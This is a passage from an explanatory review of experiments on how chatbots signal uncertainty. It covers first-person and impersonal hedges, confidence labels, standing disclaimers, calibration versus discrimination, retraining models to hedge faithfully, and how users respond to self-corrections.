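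People do seem to learn some of the pattern from errors alone. In another experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, participants saw a mix of mathematics and trivia questions, and the confident errors affected only one of the two subjects. Participants lowered their bets on that subject by 0.94 cents, but they also lowered their bets on the other by 0.53 cents, even though the system was as reliable there as before.

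The pattern in that experiment was unusually easy to learn because there were only two topics, each question was labeled with its topic, and participants found out immediately whether each answer was right. Chatbot users rarely get such immediate feedback, and an error on one topic is a poor guide to the chatbot's accuracy on the many others they ask about. As chatbots become more accurate, users also see fewer errors to learn from.

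Developers test their systems on thousands of questions, so they are much better placed to find these patterns and tell users about them. How users would respond is less certain. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared, within the same experiment, how carefully people check answers on riskier and safer subjects. Someone who learns that a chatbot often gets drug interactions wrong might call a pharmacist about ibuprofen but still accept the chatbot's spelling advice, or might trust it a little less on both.

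## What happens on average when a chatbot says it is unsure

In the experiments on human advisers, advisers lost credibility by admitting doubt when people never learned whether the advice was right. People who ask chatbots about medicines usually don't find out either. Kim and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI search tool's answers express uncertainty, and later researchers, including Villavicencio and colleagues, have adapted their design.

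### Hedges placed at random

Kim and colleagues recruited 404 U.S. crowdworkers in September 2023. Each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, chosen because most people would not know the answers and a quick search would not settle them. Participants could consult any source. One group worked without AI, and three groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine called "AI system A". The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which the researchers had queried that July. They picked the questions so that four of its answers were right and four were wrong.

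The first of these three groups saw answers that began with "Yes" or "No". In the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. This separates the effect of the wording from the effect of hedging actual errors.

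| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Intention to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges made people agree with the AI less, answer more accurately, feel less confident in the AI and want to use it less. All four differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures.

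People who never saw the AI's answers still matched 58.4% of them, so much of the agreement in the other groups would have happened anyway. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and seeing them without hedges lowered participants' accuracy by 10.3 percentage points. First-person hedges recovered 8.9 of those points. They helped mainly by reducing the harm from bad advice, and a more accurate AI would have done less harm to begin with.

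First-person hedges made people least inclined to use the system, even though the version with these hedges gave them the best results. The hedges barely changed people's opinion of the system's ability and honesty (3.86, compared with 3.90 for plain answers), but one participant called it "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it".

### Hedged and unhedged answers in the same group

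Only half of the answers in the hedging groups carried a hedge, so Kim and colleagues could also compare how the same people treated hedged and unhedged answers. In the first-person group, people said they had based their final answer on the AI's answer in 57% of cases when it was hedged and 73% when it was not. They reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

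Despite these changes in behaviour, people in this group were not significantly more accurate when the AI's answer was hedged (75.7%) than when it was not (73.6%). Both figures are well above the 63.9% for people who saw only plain answers. Perhaps seeing hedges on some answers made people warier of all of them. This group may also have happened to be better at the task, although random assignment makes a large difference in ability unlikely.

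An exploratory analysis separated the questions that the AI got right from those it got wrong:

| Participants' accuracy | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Because the questions had only two possible answers, these figures also show how often people accepted the AI's answer. First-person hedges reduced acceptance of right answers by 3.0 percentage points and of wrong answers by 8.4. Impersonal hedges reduced acceptance by 11.7 and 15.2 points, respectively. The gap between the two acceptance rates widened by 5.4 points with first-person hedges and 3.5 points with impersonal ones, so people relied on the AI less overall and slightly more selectively.

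People cannot use randomly placed hedges to work out which answers to reject. If the gain in selectivity is real, it must have come from what people did after reading the hedge, such as searching the web or thinking harder about whether the answer made sense.

### When does untargeted hedging pay?

Half of the AI's answers were wrong in this experiment, which made doubt unusually useful. Kim and colleagues do not estimate how hedging would work with a more accurate system, but their figures allow a rough calculation. If *p* is the share of answers that the AI gets right, the change in users' accuracy from adding a first-person hedge, in percentage points, is:

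change = 8.4 × (1 − *p*) − 3.0 × *p*

The gain and the loss cancel out when *p* is 8.4 / (8.4 + 3.0), or about 74%. For impersonal hedges, the break-even point is 15.2 / (15.2 + 11.7), or about 57%. Impersonal hedges saved people from more wrong answers, but they also put people off so many more right ones that they stop helping on balance at a lower *p*.

| Share of AI answers that are right | Change with first-person hedge | Change with impersonal hedge |
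|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.7 points | +1.8 points |
| 80% | −0.7 points | −6.3 points |
| 95% | −2.4 points | −10.4 points |

If the chatbot in the earlier examples, which gets 80 of 100 questions right, hedged on randomly chosen answers, first-person hedges would barely change users' accuracy and impersonal ones would clearly lower it. If the chatbot were 95% accurate, both kinds of hedge would lower users' accuracy.

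This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Wrongly believing that ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets may be much worse than wrongly believing that it isn't and taking something else. At 95% accuracy, a first-person hedge would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For an impersonal hedge, the harm would have to be about 15 times as great. Some medical questions probably meet the lower threshold, but most questions about history or spelling don't.

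#### How far to trust the break-even points

The true break-even points could be far above or below 74% and 57%, because the estimates behind them are imprecise. The first-person group had 92 people, so each percentage in its row comes from about 184 answers, and the 3.0-point loss amounts to five or six answers. Even at 50% AI accuracy, where the calculation predicts a gain, the experiment found no significant difference between hedged and unhedged answers.

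The results also depend on what the hedged answers are compared with. When Kim and colleagues compared whole groups, hedging improved participants' accuracy on questions the AI got wrong without reducing it on those the AI got right. On that basis, first-person hedges would not harm accuracy however good the AI was, but their benefit would shrink towards zero as errors became rarer. The comparison between groups is more useful for deciding whether a chatbot should hedge at all, because it includes any effect on how people treat unhedged answers. Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within a group is better for deciding whether to hedge a particular answer.

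The yes-or-no format also makes hedging look more useful than it otherwise would, because anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. If people who rejected a wrong answer found the right one only 60% of the time, as in the earlier examples, the break-even point for first-person hedges would fall from 74% to about 63%.

Finally, the answers date from July 2023, and the researchers selected them to include many errors. Chatbots have become much more accurate since then, which makes the lower rows of the table more relevant. But people who have found a chatbot reliable may react differently to its hedges, either ignoring them or taking them more seriously because they are rare. The experiment does not show which, because its participants used an error-prone chatbot for about 20 minutes.

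### How people interpret a hedge

Of the 186 participants who saw hedges, 102 took them at face value, thinking the system was unsure because it could not answer the question, for instance when its sources conflicted. Only five saw the hedge as encouragement to check for themselves. A few suspected other motives, such as avoiding liability or trying to seem more human.

People also explained the doubt differently depending on the wording. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. This may explain why only first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. A similar distinction, between an unsure adviser and an event that is hard to predict, mattered in the experiments on sports forecasts.

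Stronger wording can have a far larger effect. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers that came with different expressions of confidence.

| Wording before the answer | Share of people who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

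In the medical experiment, by contrast, people still agreed with 73% of the answers that had first-person hedges. Those hedges introduced a full explanation with links to sources, which gave people other reasons to believe the answer. The word "maybe" might also signal more doubt than "it seems". A hedge probably matters most when people have little other information to judge an answer by, so results from short trivia answers may greatly overstate its effect on the longer replies that chatbots usually give.

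Showing uncertainty as a number did not work as well as a first-person hedge. Villavicencio and colleagues showed one group in their experiment a bar with the model's estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer. This group was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% for people who saw no uncertainty information. The two groups agreed with the AI about equally often, and neither difference was significant. The bar made people less confident in their final answers, so it may have unsettled them without helping them choose.

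### Hedging in real conversations

Participants in these experiments knew that researchers were studying how they used AI. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) instead studied 489,283 replies users sent to chatbots in real conversations. They used a language model to sort the replies to checkable claims into three groups: accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") and challenging it by saying it was wrong. Users checked or challenged the answer about 29% of the time.

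People generally checked and challenged answers more often when the wording was uncertain. Uncertainty was also the only feature linked slightly more strongly to checking than to challenging. This fits the medical experiment, in which hedges led people to search more.

But the data cannot show that the hedges caused the checking, because a hard question may make both the chatbot and the user unsure. The records also don't show what users did outside the chat, so a user who called a pharmacist and then moved on to another question would count as accepting the answer. A user who only asked the chatbot "Are you sure?" would count as checking, even though the reply would come from the same system that may have made the mistake.

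### Confidence labels and sources

A developer can display a chatbot's doubt beside the answer instead of putting it into the wording. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this with 5,151 U.S. adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose.

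Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons, either alone or with confident or doubtful wording. High and low confidence each appeared on both right and wrong answers.

These additions made little difference. On a 5-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also received 3.77 and 3.62, so the labels, which were unrelated to correctness, affected ratings as much as correctness itself did. Confidence indicators tended to have less effect on the medical question, although people in the researchers' separate survey said health was where they most wanted to know how uncertain an AI was.

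Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had any measurable effect on trust. Trust rose by about 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Trust fell by 0.15 points more on average when the chatbot had displayed high confidence. Warren and colleagues see this as a sign that people judge confident errors more harshly, as participants in the betting experiments did. Part of the difference may also arise because high confidence tended to raise people's initial opinion of the chatbot, so that opinion had further to fall.

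The experiment measured participants' first impressions of a single screenshot, and they did not have to act on the chatbot's answer, so it provides little evidence about reliance. The results collected after participants learned the correct answer also apply only to users who find it out.

Interviews with eight people suggest one reason confidence labels may not work well. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely it matched its source. One person assumed that a highly confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so "I wouldn't need to do that". Anyone who reads a label this way will check less than someone who sees 85% as a 15% chance of error.

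### Confident and hedged reasoning

Many chatbots now show the reasoning behind their answers, and that reasoning can also express confidence or doubt. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people to read an AI system's step-by-step reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" to convey doubt and "definitely" and "obvious" to convey confidence.

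| Tone of the reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported significantly fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident, but its tone did not significantly affect their agreement or trust. The difference between hedged and neutral reasoning could be due to chance, so the study supports avoiding a confident tone more than it supports adding hedges.

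Even the effect of a confident tone is hard to interpret. The averages appear to include the sound reasoning, which 15.5% of people wrongly said contained an error. A confident tone may therefore have made people worse at spotting errors, or less inclined to report an error whether or not there was one. Park and colleagues found the largest effect when a step was missing, which was also the error people noticed least often.

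### Standing disclaimers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a standing disclaimer with highlighting of the words a model was least sure of. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the U.S. law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from a language model. In the disclaimer group, every piece of advice ended with a message that began "Remember to verify this information".

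The results for the logic questions were as follows:

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% |
| Held out against wrong advice | 44% | 56% | 62% |

Highlighting made people resist wrong advice significantly more often, but they also seemed to switch to right advice less often, which suggests they relied on advice less overall. The disclaimer did better than plain advice on both measures. Bo and colleagues combine the measures by dividing the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. This ratio rose from 1.17 with plain advice to 1.62 with the disclaimer, the study's only significant improvement in the ratio.

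This is surprising, because the disclaimer was the same whether the advice was right or wrong. It may have led people to reread the argument, and people are more likely to notice a flaw on a second reading. Rereading could help with logic puzzles, which contain everything needed to find the answer, but not with a question about drug interactions. The disclaimer did not significantly improve this ratio for the bean jars, where a second look would reveal less.

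The result could also be a fluke. Its p-value was 0.04, and it rests on two logic questions and was one of 12 comparisons of the same ratio. Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups. In the health experiment by Liao and Sundar, a warning icon on its own did not reduce people's trust in false answers.

People saw this disclaimer only four times, whereas someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day would see it more than 3,000 times a year. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that keeps appearing without cause.

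#### Why a warning on every answer can't help people choose

A warning helps someone choose between answers only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The chance that an answer is wrong, given that it carries a warning, is:

P(wrong | warning) = P(warning | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(warning)

If every answer carries the warning, P(warning | wrong) and P(warning) are both 1, so the formula reduces to P(wrong), the chance of an error before the warning appeared. For a chatbot that gets 80 of 100 questions right, that chance is 20% with or without the warning. Hedging half of the answers at random doesn't help either, because the hedged and unhedged halves contain the same share of errors.

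A standing disclaimer can still correct someone who thinks chatbots are never wrong, but few users seem to need this. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% of people who used AI at least monthly said a chatbot gave them false or inaccurate information in the past 30 days.

The disclaimer can also prompt people to check, but it doesn't show which answers to check first. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong and someone has time to look up 20. If they choose at random, they will find about 4 of the errors. They can do better by using their own knowledge to pick out suspicious answers, but they could have done that without the disclaimer. One remedy Bo and colleagues suggest for alarm fatigue is to show the warning only when errors are especially likely, which would also help people choose which answers to check.

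## Why a hedge has to fall on the wrong answers

A hedge that appears mostly on wrong answers can show people which answers to doubt, unlike a standing disclaimer or a randomly placed hedge. Suppose the chatbot that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly hedges on 70% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 8 | 14 | 36% |
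| Unhedged answers | 72 | 6 | 92% |

If the chatbot instead hedged on 22 answers at random, about 80% of the answers in each row would be right.

The users in the earlier examples get 60% of questions right on their own. They should accept the unhedged answers here and work out the 22 hedged ones themselves, which would give them about 85 right answers, compared with 80 for accepting everything. If the hedges were random, the same approach would give them about 76. Someone who gets only 30% right alone should accept even the hedged answers, because 36% of those are right.

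A more accurate chatbot has to place its hedges more precisely. If it got 95 of 100 questions right but still hedged on the same share of its errors and the same share of its right answers, 73% of its hedged answers would be right. Users who get 60% right on their own would then do worse by replacing the hedged answers with their own. They would do better only if the chatbot hedged on fewer than about 5.5% of its right answers. The hedges would still help users decide which answers to check. Checking the 13 hedged answers would find three or four of the five errors, while checking 13 at random would usually find one or none.

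### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Researchers usually score it by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and averaging the gap in each group:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

A score of 0 is perfect. A system that is 90% confident on average but right 70% of the time scores at least 0.2.

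Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and random hedges score 0.50. The hedges in the table above score 0.80.

A system can score well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. If the chatbot said "80% sure" after every answer, its calibration would be perfect, but its discrimination would be 0.5 and users couldn't tell which answers to reject. If it said "99% sure" after every right answer and "98% sure" after every wrong one, it would be badly overconfident, but anyone who noticed the pattern could catch every error.

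People can learn such patterns if they find out often enough whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI system's answers to a visual puzzle, each with a confidence percentage. Participants judged whether each answer was right and immediately learned the result. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but for some participants the percentages were systematically too high or too low.

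By the last 10 of 50 rounds, participants judged 86% of answers correctly when the AI was well calibrated, 87% when it was overconfident and 88% when it was underconfident, so poor calibration did little lasting harm. When the researchers reversed the signal, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

Chatbot users rarely get feedback like this, so calibration still matters for them. Li and Steyvers estimate that, before any feedback, participants assumed an AI reporting 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. But no amount of experience with an AI helps if its confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right.

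### An experiment with well-placed and badly placed hedges

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much it matters where hedges fall. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person who can see a target pattern tells an AI which pieces to place. The AI chooses from 24 pieces, many of them alike, such as two pink spirals that turn in opposite directions. The person normally can't see what the AI has placed, so they have to rely on its messages.

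The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people in the UK, who played the person giving instructions. For each move, participants rated how likely the AI was to have chosen the intended piece, then said whether they would carry on, undo the move, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The AI had chosen the intended piece about 36% of the time.

Each participant saw one of five versions. Some saw only the AI's default message, which often just repeated the instruction. Others also saw a precise description of the piece it had placed. Two more groups saw the description and, on some moves, a hedge. For one of these groups, the researchers used the right answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. The other group saw a hedge when the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty was high. The last group saw the default message and the board.

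| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description and researchers' hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description and AI's own hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Default message and board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

People who saw only the default message accepted right and wrong moves equally often. With descriptions and the researchers' hedges, people accepted less than half as many wrong moves and nearly as many right ones. They did about as well as people who could see the board.

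The hedges account for only about half of that improvement. Descriptions alone cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, because a person who asked for a pink spiral can spot the mistake when the AI says it placed a yellow piece with stripes. Adding the researchers' hedges cut acceptance by another 21 points. This second drop was statistically significant, but the accompanying increase in the gap was significant only under the less strict of two corrections for multiple comparisons.

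The AI's own hedges produced no significant improvement over descriptions alone, and the gap was smaller with them (10.0 points, compared with 21.5). They made the AI sound as unsure as the researchers' hedges did, but they did little to single out the wrong moves. Of the 42 moves the AI hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. On the moves in this experiment, the AI's uncertainty had a discrimination score of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

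Even perfectly placed hedges might do less for a better system. At the AI's accuracy in the experiment, people made the appropriate choice on 56% of moves with descriptions alone and 67% with the researchers' hedges added. If the same acceptance rates held for an AI that was right 80% of the time, those figures would be about 71% and 72%. The gain nearly disappears because the hedges also made people slightly warier of right moves, although that effect wasn't significant and would probably shrink with fewer errors to hedge.

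Participants were also judging recordings, and their choices had no effect on the puzzle. People in the middle of a task might be less willing to stop and question a move.

#### Does a missing hedge reassure people?

Once some answers carry a hedge, people may assume that the others are safe. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which presents a tool for highlighting fallacies in online text, describes this as the implied truth effect, the tendency to see unlabelled content as more accurate than it is. Some reassurance is justified if the hedges are informative. In the example at the start of this section, an unhedged answer is right 92% of the time, compared with 80% for answers in general. But people may stop checking altogether and miss the six remaining errors.

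Poelitz and colleagues compared acceptance of the same moves with and without hedges. Both columns below include descriptions.

| Who placed the hedges | Type of move | Accepted without hedges | Accepted with hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Wrong, hedged | 59% | 34% |
| Researchers | Wrong, not hedged | 51% | 37% |
| Researchers | Right, not hedged | 79% | 74% |
| AI | Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
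| AI | Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| AI | Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| AI | Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

When the AI placed the hedges, acceptance of the errors it left unhedged rose from 56% to 62%, as the implied truth effect would predict, but the paper reports no significance test for that increase. When the researchers placed them, acceptance of unhedged errors fell from 51% to 37%, which may have happened because seeing some hedges made people read all of the descriptions more carefully.

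The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues gives no sign of reassurance either. Their figures imply that people accepted unhedged wrong answers no more often when other answers had hedges than when none did. But those participants used the system only briefly, and reassurance seems more likely to develop over months of use, as people learn that unhedged answers are usually right.

In the puzzle experiment, the clearest harm from badly placed hedges was that people accepted fewer correct moves. They accepted 87% of correct moves that had no hedge and 49% of those that had one.

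### What models can detect and what users can see

A chatbot can place hedges well only if some internal signal distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that such a signal existed but hardly reached users. They measured each model's internal confidence by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They also asked people, 301 in all, to read the model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right.

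| Discrimination score | Model's internal confidence | People, usual explanation | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

People who read the usual explanations did only a little better than chance at telling which answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no more accurate.

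The last column shows the results when the wording followed the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" on doubtful answers and "I am sure" on others. This closed roughly a third to two-thirds of the gap between people's scores and the model's. The researchers simulated this result. Participants saw every kind of wording, and the researchers afterwards kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between confidence levels to produce good scores on the same data. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, the GPT-3.5 score was 0.65 instead of 0.69, which is still better than with the usual explanations.

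Knowing which answers to doubt did not help these participants answer more accurately. The multiple-choice questions were hard, and when people changed the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they replaced. They were like the user who gets only 30% right alone and should accept even hedged answers. A well-placed hedge would have helped them more if they could have looked things up.

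These models are now old, but the puzzle experiment found similar problems in newer ones. GPT-4.1 assigned an average probability of 97% to its chosen piece but was right 53% of the time, for a calibration error of 0.44. A standard correction that makes probabilities less extreme reduced the error to 0.16, but discrimination stayed about the same (0.64 before and 0.62 after). Fixing only the calibration would therefore make the AI sound suitably modest without helping users find its mistakes.

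Poelitz and colleagues also found a kind of error that the models could barely detect. When the researchers added pieces that closely resembled the right one, the models made many more mistakes but reported only slightly more uncertainty. They tended to choose a single lookalike, with almost as much confidence as they had shown in the right piece. A chatbot that confuses two medicines with similar names might fail in the same way, and a hedge based on its own uncertainty would then not appear.

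### How well current models place their hedges

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured how well models' wording separated right answers from wrong ones. They collected people's ratings of how confident thousands of phrases sounded, then trained a small program to score new answers in the same way. These are some of the discrimination scores on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions:

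| Model | Asked normally | Told to hedge when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |

When people asked GPT-5 questions in the ordinary way, its wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and telling it to hedge made little difference. Its numerical confidence scores had a discrimination of 0.72, so it had useful information that its wording left out. The instruction to hedge greatly improved Claude Sonnet 4's discrimination, and a developer could add it without users having to do anything. The discrimination scores count a refusal as zero confidence, so part of a high score may come from declining hard questions instead of hedging on them.

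A model can also show doubt by asking a question. In the puzzle task, GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of the instructions it received with images, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-4.1 on 3.5%. GPT-5 asked about twice as often where the original AI had chosen the wrong piece (22%) as where it had chosen the right one (11%). The other two asked too rarely to show whether they also asked more often where the choice was wrong.

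GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is the newest model in any of these tests. Its uncertainty predicted its errors in the puzzle with a discrimination score of 0.66, better than GPT-4.1's 0.55 but well below the 0.80 in the invented example. Later models may do better, and results on puzzle pieces are a poor guide to results on medical questions.

Users notice some of these failings. Participants in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues often took displayed uncertainty as a reason to slow down and check, along with clues such as weak reasoning or irrelevant links. But some said the AI's certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers", which made them less willing to use it.

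### Training models to hedge faithfully

Ordinary training tends to make models sound confident, so several research groups have tried to retrain them. Most aim for faithful hedging, in which the wording matches the model's own confidence. They usually estimate that confidence by asking the model the same question many times and checking how often its answers agree.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, had three small models answer thousands of questions ten times each. The researchers added a phrase to each answer to reflect how consistent the answers were, such as "possible" for about 50% consistency and "very likely" for 80% to 90%, and then trained the models on the results. On a faithfulness score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated, the models rose from about 0.52 to between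 0.71 and 0.79. Accuracy fell slightly, by up to 3.6 percentage points for the model tested most fully. Some of the resulting answers would puzzle a user. For example, the reply to a question about who directed the film *Two of Us* was "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us".

A newer method also rewards models for judging their own performance. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained small models to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The models earned more credit for faithful scores if they had also correctly predicted how faithful those scores would be. Another model then turned the scores into hedges. On a revised version of the faithfulness score, two 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.82 and 0.83, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61),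 even though the larger models were specifically instructed to hedge faithfully.

A faithful model isn't necessarily more useful. The small model that scored 0.82 answered only 41% of questions correctly, compared with 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Suppose a user spotted every error the small model made and replaced each one with their own answer, which was right 60% of the time. They would end with about 76 right answers in 100, slightly fewer than if they had accepted every answer from Gemini.

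Faithful hedging also fails to flag errors that a model makes consistently. If a chatbot gives the same wrong answer about ibuprofen every time, a faithful version of that answer would contain no hedge. Faithfulness helps users find errors only to the extent that a model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones. Neither paper tested whether people relied on the retrained models more appropriately.

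### What "very likely" means

Even well-placed hedges can mislead if readers understand the words differently from how the model uses them. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) asked whether models at least use each hedging phrase consistently. For 13 models and 11 sets of questions, they calculated the average internal confidence behind phrases such as "I think".

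Most phrases reflected similar levels of confidence, and those levels shifted with the subject. Someone who had learned what GPT-5's phrases meant on one set of questions could estimate its confidence on similar questions to within about 0.11 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set, the average error rose to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with average errors of 0.08 and 0.12.

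Models tended to rank phrases in a similar order across sets of questions, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. Users of such a model can therefore learn more from whether it hedges than from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

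People and models also attach different probabilities to the same words. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined earlier studies into a list of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. They found that models often use "possible" at considerably higher confidence than a human reader would assume, which could lead people to reject good answers. When the researchers used the human ratings to judge which answers from two models were right, they did better than chance in seven of eight tests, but worse than chance on GPT-4o's answers to a set of school mathematics problems.

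Models have difficulty choosing the right word for a probability even when they are given the probability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models, most of them small but including GPT-5.4, by having them describe predictions about floods, cancer and other events using a fixed list of phrases. The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same numbers, but stronger phrases did not reliably go with higher probabilities. They did even worse when describing how certain a prediction was. Giving them the summary figures directly, so that they had nothing to calculate, did not solve the problem.

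A developer could choose the hedge shown to users based on the model's measured accuracy instead of relying on the model's choice of words. Duan and colleagues give each phrase a new value for each model, based on how often the answers containing it are right. If a model's "possible" answers about medicines were right 85% of the time, the developer could show users "very likely" instead. But the values would need checking for each subject and each new version of the model, since the same phrase can mean different things across subjects and versions.

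## Self-correction and apology

A chatbot can hedge an answer before the user acts on it, or change the answer after giving it. Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood pressure tablets, and the chatbot first says yes and then no. How much they should trust the second answer depends on why the chatbot changed it.

| What happens | Example | Reason to prefer the new answer |
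|---|---|---|
| Unprompted correction | The chatbot goes back over its answer and finds that it confused two medicines | Good, if it changes wrong answers far more often than right ones |
| Correction after new evidence | The user pastes in the leaflet from the packet | As good as the evidence |
| Giving way to an objection | The user writes "I don't think that's right" | Weak, unless the user knows the subject |
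| Apology | The chatbot says it is sorry for the confusion | None |

Sound corrections and needless retractions are hard to tell apart in a conversation, because either can begin with a sentence like "I apologise for the mistake".

### Corrected typing errors

The best-known experiments on self-correction used typing errors. *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch, 2024) covers customer service agents in text chats, with 3,399 participants across its studies. The agent made a typo such as "helo" for "help", then corrected it by sending "*help" in the next message.

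In one experiment, 518 people chatted with an agent that asked them ten personal questions. They rated how human it seemed on a 7-point scale. The average was 4.07 when the agent corrected its typing errors, 3.50 when it left them uncorrected and 3.45 when it made none, so errors alone had no measurable effect.

The correction might have worked simply by drawing attention to the error. Afterwards, 38% of the people who saw uncorrected errors could not identify them, compared with 15% of those who saw corrected ones. But the results stayed the same when the researchers excluded everyone who could not identify the errors, so attention is not the whole explanation.

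Participants in that experiment did not know whether the agent was a person. In another, with 386 people, the researchers told some of them:

| What participants heard about the agent | No typing error | Corrected typing error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.14 | 4.97 |
| It was a human employee | 3.78 | 5.30 |
| It was a chatbot | 2.53 | 3.25 |

The effect was weaker for a known chatbot, which still scored below the midpoint of the scale after correcting itself. No group in this experiment saw uncorrected errors, so it cannot show whether people responded to the correction or to the error.

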